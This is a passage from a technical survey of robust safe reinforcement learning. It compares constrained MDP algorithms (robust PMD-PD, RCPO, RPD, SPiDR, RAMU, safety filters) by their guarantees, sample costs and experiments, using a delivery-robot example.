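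Sample bounds don't measure the computation needed to solve a problem, which is what NP-hardness concerns. The 3-SAT problems are hard even for a planner who knows every kernel in the set and so needs no samples.

### Comparing the guarantees

In the table, robust evaluation means computing the worst-case value, and the costs-to-go, of each quantity in its own kernel.

| Method | What it works on | Access needed | Published guarantee | Main assumptions |
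|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epigraph method | The largest violation, counting the cost threshold as a limit | Robust evaluation | None in general; about $\epsilon^{-4}$ iterations per threshold under extra conditions; best policy visited | One kernel, or one set of costs-to-go, is worst; any state can be a start |
| RNPG, margin known | The larger of scaled cost and tightened violation | Robust evaluation | About $\epsilon^{-2}\xi^{-2}$ iterations; best policy visited; no violation | Optimal policy leaves the margin; very small changes in probability; one policy best from every start |
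| RNPG, margin unknown | The larger of scaled cost and violation | Robust evaluation | About $\epsilon^{-4}$ iterations; best policy visited; violation up to $\epsilon$ | As above, without the margin |
| RRPO | A broken constraint if there is one, otherwise the cost | Robust evaluation | About $\epsilon^{-2}$ iterations; best policy visited; extra error of order $c$ in cost and violation | Every policy visits every state |
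| RCVI | Reward and remaining budget at each step | Samples from the nominal model at any state and action | About $SAH^5/\epsilon^2$ samples; one policy with memory; violation up to $\epsilon$ | Comparison only with policies that are safe on every trajectory |
| Robust PMD-PD | The weighted sum under one shared kernel | A simulator with adjustable transitions | About $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples; average over rounds | Slater's condition |

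Robust PMD-PD's $\epsilon^{-3}$ bound counts samples, while the $\epsilon^{-2}$ bounds of RNPG and RRPO count iterations, so the exponents can't be used to rank the methods. Each iteration of RNPG or RRPO requires a robust evaluation of every quantity, which takes about $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples, so their totals are about $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples. When the margin is unknown, RNPG's proof requires the objective to be accurate to within a multiple of $\epsilon^2$. Each evaluation then takes about $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples, and the total is about $\epsilon^{-8}$.

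Ma and colleagues write that RRPO's iteration count matches the best lower bound for ordinary CMDPs, but that bound, from Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, counts samples, not iterations.

The sample counts for RCVI and robust PMD-PD come with different guarantees. RCVI's $\epsilon^{-2}$ is for a single policy compared with a restricted set of policies, while robust PMD-PD's $\epsilon^{-3}$ is for an average over many policies compared with the true optimum. A designer who has to deploy one policy first needs to know whether the guarantee covers a single policy and which kernel is used to measure the constraints.

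### Regret against the true optimum

Bossens and Nitanda reply to the objection that multipliers can fail when there is a duality gap. They measure regret, the average excess cost over the rounds of training, against the primal optimum, which is the lowest worst-case cost of any policy that meets all the constraints. Their convergence theorem for robust PMD-PD bounds this regret and the average constraint violation, and a theorem of this kind can hold without strong duality.

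The reply is correct about the cost, but a policy can easily achieve a low cost by breaking the constraints. If the delivery robot always drives fast, its worst-case lateness is 0.20, well below the primal optimum of 0.28, so its regret is negative. The theorem must rule out such policies through its bound on violations, and the strength of that bound depends on the kernel used to measure them. Robust PMD-PD measures violations in the kernel that is worst for the weighted sum. Once the robot's multiplier has fallen to zero, the violation no longer shows up in training, and both averages look satisfactory.

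Averaging would still be a problem even if the algorithm measured each constraint in its own worst kernel. In Ma and colleagues' two-state example, suppose the training rounds are split 55/45 between the two deterministic policies, as in the mixture described earlier. The regret is again negative and the average violation is zero, but neither policy is close to the best single one. The guarantee would therefore suit only a designer willing to draw a policy at random for each episode.

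The reply therefore shows that a duality gap does not by itself invalidate the theorem, but not that the algorithm finds a single policy that is safe under every kernel, as the RCMDP requires. RNPG and RRPO come closer to this because they evaluate each constraint in its own worst kernel and return a single policy. A designer who uses robust PMD-PD can add the same safeguard by evaluating the constraints this way for every policy saved from training, then keeping the policy with the lowest objective value among those that satisfy them all.

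## Comparing other approaches to robust safe reinforcement learning

Robust mirror descent protects an expected sum of costs against changed transition probabilities, and it needs a simulator in which the designer can change them. Some other methods need less access to the simulator, and others deal with threats that an RCMDP leaves out, such as a faulty sensor or an accident that must never happen.

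### Trust-region updates

Trust-region methods also keep each new policy close to the last one, but they cap the KL divergence between the two, whereas mirror descent charges for it. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, apply this idea to the full RCMDP. In terms of costs, each round of their algorithm, robust constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), has four steps:

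1. Find the kernel that is worst for the cost and the kernel that is worst for the constraint.
2. Estimate the costs-to-go and the state visits under each kernel.
3. Hold the first kernel fixed and lower the cost as far as possible within an average KL divergence of $\delta$ from the current policy.
4. If the result breaks a linear approximation to the constraint under the second kernel, replace it with the nearest policy that does not.

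For a policy stored as a table, steps 3 and 4 together give

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_k(a\mid s)\exp\Big(-\eta\,Q^0_k(s,a)-\mu\,\frac{d^1_k(s)}{d^0_k(s)}\,Q^1_k(s,a)\Big),$$

where 0 marks the cost under its worst kernel and 1 the constraint under its own. The cap $\delta$ determines $\eta$, and $\mu\ge 0$ is just large enough to satisfy the approximate constraint. This is a KL mirror descent step with $\mu$ as the multiplier. RCPO works out $\mu$ afresh in every round instead of adding up past violations, so there is no starting multiplier to get wrong.

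With $\delta=0.01$ and a start at $x=0.5$, the delivery robot moves to 0.571. The next improvement step would take it to 0.640, but the projection brings it back to 0.6, where it stays. RCPO also reaches the right policy in Ma and colleagues' two-state example, despite the duality gap. In larger problems, RCPO can stop at a policy that is only locally best.

The theorem limits how much the worst-case reward can fall in one round and how far the new policy can violate the constraint, but it doesn't guarantee convergence. Both limits contain a factor of $A/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is 2 million for two actions and $\gamma=0.99$, so they are informative only for tiny steps. Sun and colleagues write that RCPO ensures constraint satisfaction throughout training, but the theorem allows some violation in every round.

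"Robust constrained Markov decision processes and mirror descent policy optimisation" tests RCPO on three small tasks with KL uncertainty sets. In the gambler's problem, RCPO satisfied the constraint throughout training and earned almost as much reward as robust value iteration, which ignores the constraint. R3C and two non-robust methods violated it. On Frozen Lake, where an agent must cross ice without falling into holes, only RCPO satisfied the constraint. On the third task, every method did. In a larger physics simulation with added noise, RCPO earned much more reward than three non-robust methods. R3C, the only other method that combined robustness with constraints, was tested only on the small tasks.

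### Learning the worst case from ordinary samples

RCPO has to run its policy under each worst kernel. With a contamination set this is unnecessary, as Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) show in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The adversary in such a set can send the process to any state with probability $\beta$, so the robust Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma(1-\beta)\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)V(s')+\gamma\beta\max_u V(u)\Big].$$

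Runs in the nominal environment are enough to estimate the first sum, and the maximum is the largest entry in the table of values. The algorithm, robust primal-dual (RPD), learns one table for the cost and another for the constraint.

The maximum has kinks that complicate gradient steps, so RPD replaces it with $\frac1\sigma\ln\sum_u e^{\sigma V(u)}$. This overestimates the maximum by at most $\ln S/\sigma$, an error in the safe direction. With 100 states, $\sigma=100$, $\beta=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the resulting values are at most 0.083 too high.

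RPD also pulls the multiplier towards zero, as Montenegro and colleagues do to stop the circling, but weakens the pull over time so that the bias fades. After about $\epsilon^{-4}$ rounds, at least one round has produced a policy and multiplier within about $\epsilon$ of a stationary point, where gradient steps would change neither. This guarantee holds even when there is a duality gap. In Ma and colleagues' example, the right policy is a stationary point even though it is not the best reply to any multiplier, but poor policies can also be stationary points.

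The policy from that round violates the constraint by at most $2\epsilon$, provided its multiplier is below the cap. The published pseudocode instead returns the last policy, which the theorem doesn't cover. When RPD has to estimate the values from samples, each round needs estimates accurate to about $\epsilon^2$, so the total is about $\epsilon^{-8}$ samples.

Wang, Miao and Zou compared RPD with a non-robust method and with a heuristic that combines robust values with an ordinary policy gradient. On random problems, Frozen Lake and a taxi task, both robust methods satisfied the worst-case constraint, and RPD earned more reward. The constraint quantities were largely random numbers, so the tests don't represent any particular hazard. The uncertainty sets were also harsh, since with $\beta=0.2$ the adversary gets at least one free move in ten steps 89% of the time.

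Sun and colleagues criticise the earlier RCPG algorithm for ignoring that the worst kernel changes with the policy. This objection goes too far, because if the worst kernel is unique, its response to a small policy change has no first-order effect on the cost. Holding the kernel fixed therefore gives the correct gradient, and their own approximation relies on this. The gradient is wrong, however, if a program combines worst-case costs-to-go with state visits from the nominal model.

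### Rewarding progress towards a target

A Lyapunov function $\Phi$ measures how far a system is from a target state. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and if it never rises along any path, a system that starts near the target stays near it. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2021), in *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs*, add the bonus $\Phi(s)-\Phi(s')$ to RCPG's reward, so that a robot receives extra reward as it moves closer to its target.

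Their claim that this doesn't change which policies are best is not true in general. Over a run of fixed length, the bonuses add up to $\Phi(s_0)-\Phi(s_T)$, which depends on where the run ends. If staying put earns 0.5 and moving one metre closer earns nothing, a bonus of 1 for moving makes it the better choice in a one-step run. With discounting, the bonus should be $\Phi(s)-\gamma\Phi(s')$. If $\Phi$ is bounded, the discounted sum of these bonuses is $\Phi(s_0)$ on every infinite trajectory, so they can speed up learning without changing the problem under any kernel.

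Russel and colleagues also propose a constraint that requires the expected total decrease in $\Phi$ to be at least zero, and conclude that the resulting policy is stable. But stability requires that $\Phi$ not increase at any step, and a constraint on the total allows it to rise and fall again.

Their convergence theorem shows that the algorithm reaches a locally optimal policy if, for each multiplier, the policy updates have a single equilibrium to which they converge from any starting point, and the multiplier updates also have such an equilibrium. The algorithm still uses only one of the two worst kernels. The paper contains no experimental results, and a later version by Russel, Benosman and colleagues (2022), *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs for Sim2Real Transfer Learning*, leaves measuring the speed-up to future work.

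### Averaging over environments

Engineers who move policies from a simulator to a robot usually use domain randomisation. They draw friction, mass and other parameters at random, train in many simulated environments at once, and optimise average performance across them. This is easy to run in parallel and needs no adversary.

A policy can meet the safety limit on average and still violate it in one environment. Suppose the delivery robot trains in equal parts on the nominal model, the "late" kernel and the "hit" kernel. Average hits are $0.133x$, so training with a limit of 0.12 allows $x=0.9$, which gives 0.18 hits in the "hit" environment.

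SPiDR, an algorithm by As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, adds a penalty where the simulators disagree. At each step, $n$ simulators with different parameters each predict the next state from the same state and action. The algorithm adds up the variances of the predicted coordinates and replaces the constraint cost $c(s,a)$ with

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a),$$

where $v$ is that sum and $\lambda$ is a constant chosen by the designer. Any method for CMDPs can then do the training.

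The penalty comes from a bound on the real constraint cost, which is at most the simulated average plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real transitions. The safety theorem holds if the penalty is at least as large as this second term. Measuring that distance requires real data, so the penalty uses $v$, the variance of the simulators' predictions, instead. If all the simulators make the same mistake, $v$ can be close to zero where the danger is greatest. Also, when the distance between predictions falls tenfold, their variance falls a hundredfold, so a $\lambda$ that covers large errors may not cover small ones.

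The evidence from hardware is good, though it comes from few trials. As and colleagues trained policies in simulation and tested each one five times on a remote-controlled race car or ten times on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Domain randomisation satisfied the constraint in simulation but badly violated it on both machines, while SPiDR still satisfied it. SPiDR also scored better on the race car, because it drove more slowly and did not overshoot the target. In six simulated tasks, SPiDR satisfied all the constraints that domain randomisation violated. Eight simulators per step were enough in the three tasks where As and colleagues varied the number, and the extra running time was small.

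### Training in one fixed environment

Some systems have no simulator with adjustable parameters. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect data in a single environment and alter the recorded transitions afterwards. Their method, RAMU, replaces an observed next state $s'$ with

$$\tilde s'=s+(s'-s)(1+x),$$

where $x$ is random and separate for each coordinate. In their experiments $x$ lay between −0.2 and 0.2, so a recorded move of one metre became a move of between 0.8 and 1.2 metres.

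For each recorded transition, RAMU draws five altered next states, estimates the future cost from each and takes a weighted average that gives the worse ones more weight. With the published settings, the weights are about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06, starting from the worst. It does the same for the reward, giving the lowest value the most weight. Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to an adversary who changes how likely each altered model is, separately for each state and action. The adversary can't introduce a model that the designer's distribution leaves out. For instance, a coordinate that didn't change in the recorded transition can't change in the altered one, so a robot that has only driven straight never trains on a sideways skid.

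Policies were tested on five simulated control tasks, each with altered test environments. The table shows rewards and costs relative to standard safe reinforcement learning.

| Training method | Policies within the limit | Reward | Constraint cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, weighted towards bad outcomes | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU, plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
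| Domain randomisation, same parameter as the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversary disturbs actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Most of RAMU's improvement comes from simply altering the next states, since a plain average already reaches 74%. Domain randomisation helped a lot when the engineers varied the right parameter, but hardly at all otherwise. Even the best method left 18% of policies over the limit.

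Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, also alter recorded transitions, but they search for the worst alteration instead of drawing one at random. Their uncertainty set limits the optimal transport cost, a generalisation of the Wasserstein distance in which the designer chooses the cost of moving a next state. They prove that the worst kernel in this set amounts to moving each sampled next state, subject to a limit on the average cost of the moves. The adversary can therefore leave most samples unchanged and move a few a long way, for example into a wall. The method uses separate moves for the reward and the constraint, so it addresses the full RCMDP. In their experiments it was significantly safer than standard safe learning.

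Both methods alter the data only after collecting it, so the adversary never acts on the real system, but the learning policy can still do damage while it explores.

### Disturbed actions and false observations

In the action-disturbance method from the table, an adversary took over 5% of steps during training and chose actions that raised the constraint cost. From the agent's side, this is a change in the transitions. If a disturbance replaces action $a$ with action $b$ with probability $\alpha$, the next state follows

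$$(1-\alpha)\,p(\cdot\mid s,a)+\alpha\,p(\cdot\mid s,b),$$

which lies in a contamination set with $\beta=\alpha$. A policy that is robust over that set is therefore also robust to such disturbances, as long as the costs depend on the states reached and not on the action itself. A designer who expects only disturbed actions can use the smaller set above and avoid some excessive caution.

False observations are different because they leave the transitions alone and mislead the policy. If a sensor reports $o$ with probability $\nu(o\mid s)$ when the true state is $s$, the agent in effect follows

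$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_o\nu(o\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid o).$$

Suppose the delivery robot drives slowly in crowds and fast elsewhere. In a crowd, under the nominal model, it never hits anyone when it drives slowly and hits someone half the time when it drives fast. If the adversary can shift 0.1 of the transition probability, the robot's worst-case hit rate in a crowd is 0.1. An attacker who makes the crowd look like an empty corridor causes the robot to drive fast, which raises the hit rate to 0.5 without changing any transition probabilities.

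A larger uncertainty set is a poor remedy because, to cover this attack, it would have to include dynamics in which driving slowly has the same consequences as driving fast. In the worst case, the robot would then gain nothing from slowing down.

To learn to handle false observations, the agent has to train with an adversary that changes what it observes, within realistic limits for the sensor. Memory can help because it lets the agent notice suspicious changes, such as a crowd vanishing between two readings. Independent sensors also help because the agent can check their readings against each other. Queeney and Benosman leave uncertain observations to future work, and robust mirror descent doesn't cover them either.

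### Limits that must hold at every step

A limit on an expected discounted sum allows some accidents and gives little weight to late ones. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a limit of 0.12, a robot that is certain to hit someone at step 212 still complies, because $0.99^{212}$ is about 0.119. If each hit costs 1 and the limit is $b$, then

$$\Pr(\text{a hit in the first } T \text{ steps})\le\frac{b}{\gamma^{\,T-1}}.$$

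For 100 steps and a limit of 0.12, the bound is 32%. Keeping the probability below 1% this way would require a limit of 0.0037.

If the constraint cost is never negative, setting the limit to zero forbids any cost. But no policy can then stay strictly below the limit, so Slater's condition fails and the guarantees for multiplier methods no longer apply.

A safety filter, or shield, checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces any action that could lead to a hazard. The designer needs a set of states from which the system can stay safe indefinitely, because a car that is still on the road may already be going too fast to stop. If the states can be listed, the designer starts with every state that is not a hazard, then repeatedly removes states where every action could lead out of the set, until there are none left to remove. The filter then allows only actions whose possible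 next states are all in the set.

This calculation depends on which next states are possible, not on how likely they are. The usual uncertainty sets can make it useless, because a total variation or contamination set gives every outcome some probability, so the calculation excludes every state. The designer has to specify physical limits instead, such as a maximum braking distance on a wet floor.

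For continuous systems, engineers often build safety filters from control barrier functions, which limit how quickly the system may approach the edge of the safe set. Queeney and colleagues note that such filters often need extra assumptions about the dynamics. Some newer filters learn to predict danger or recover from it. They don't need those assumptions, but their reliability depends on training data. Designers can also add a filter to a robustly trained policy, but the combination is a new policy, so they have to measure its cost again, and it's best to train with the filter on. False observations can cause errors in the filter as easily as in the policy.

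### What the experiments can and cannot compare

None of the experiments above includes robust mirror descent. Bossens and Nitanda compare MDPO-Robust-Lag, the neural-network version of their algorithm, only with robust constrained variants of PPO-Lagrangian, a popular multiplier method, and of RMCPMD, a mirror descent method for RMDPs. So there is no direct evidence on whether their algorithm does better or worse than RCPO, RPD, RAMU or SPiDR.

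Comparing results across papers is unreliable because the choice of test environments can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Domain randomisation produced safe policies 76% of the time in Queeney and Benosman's tests but failed on all six tasks in simulated tests by As and colleagues. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the simulated control tasks and clearly worse on the simulated race car. On the real Go1 robot, RAMU followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, though it used default settings and tuning might have improved the results.

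In their table of theorems, Bossens and Nitanda list "feasible improvement" for RCPO, convergence to a stationary point for RPD and convergence to a global optimum for their own method. That optimum is for the robust Lagrangian, and for the delivery robot it can be a policy that breaks its limit, so this comparison doesn't show which method is safer.

| Method | Disturbance | Access needed | Guarantee |
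|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PMD-PD | Changed transitions, one shared worst case | Adjustable simulator | Average over rounds, for the robust Lagrangian |
| RCPO | Changed transitions, separate worst cases | Adjustable simulator | Limits on damage per round |
| RPD | Contamination | Samples from the nominal environment | Stationary point |
| Lyapunov-based RCPG | Changed transitions, one of the worst cases | Data to build the set; samples from the worst kernel | Local optimum, under strong assumptions |
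| Domain randomisation | Parameters drawn at random | Adjustable simulator | None for a single environment |
| SPiDR | Gap between simulators and reality | Several simulators run from the same state | Safe if the penalty is large enough |
| RAMU | Reweighted random alterations | One environment | Robust over those reweightings |
| Optimal transport | Worst shifts of next states | One environment | Robust over the transport set |
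| Action adversary | Replaced actions | Intervention during training | None shown for the trained policy |
| Safety filter | Any listed next state | List of possible next states; true current state | Every step, if the list is complete |

### Choosing a method

When the model is small and known, the designer can compute each worst case exactly and so has little reason to use a shared one. RNPG, RRPO and the epigraph method are all suitable. RCPO is also worth trying, with the best safe policy saved during training. The designer can then use the robust Bellman equation to check whether the resulting policy is safe over the uncertainty set, whichever method produced it.

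If the simulator has adjustable parameters but too many states to list, SPiDR is a sensible first choice. It needs few changes to an existing training program and has been safe on real robots. An adversarial method such as MDPO-Robust-Lag or RCPO makes more sense when the danger comes from a combination of parameters that random draws would seldom produce. Each approach can also be used to check the other, for example by running the SPiDR policy on the worst kernels the adversary finds.

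If the simulator can't be changed, neither of those methods can be used. RAMU is the simpler replacement, but the optimal transport method is better for a designer who wants protection against the worst alteration. These two replacements need alterations that resemble the real danger, so the designer has to check whether scaling the recorded movements could produce the accident in question. For a small problem in which anything might occasionally go wrong, RPD is an option that needs only ordinary samples.

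Most of these methods collect new data as the policy changes, so they are harder to use with logged data alone. If the states fit in a table, the designer can estimate the nominal kernel from the log, set a separate radius for each state and action, and solve the resulting RCMDP as a small known model. Rarely tried actions then get very large radii. With three outcomes and 95% confidence, the formula given earlier puts the total variation radius above 1 for any action that appears only once or twice in the log, so the uncertainty set includes every distribution over those outcomes. The policy will avoid such actions where it can, but if every action in some state is poorly covered, there may be no feasible policy until someone collects more data. For large problems, none of the experiments above shows that training from a log alone is safe.

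When an attacker may control the sensors, the first steps are to add an independent sensor, give the policy some memory and train it against false readings. Robustness to transitions should come after these. Any safety filter should take its readings from a sensor that the attacker can't reach.

A system with a hard limit at every step needs a filter, with an RCMDP method choosing among the actions the filter allows. If the safe set is empty, better training won't help, and the engineers have to change the system itself, for example by fitting stronger brakes or lowering the top speed.
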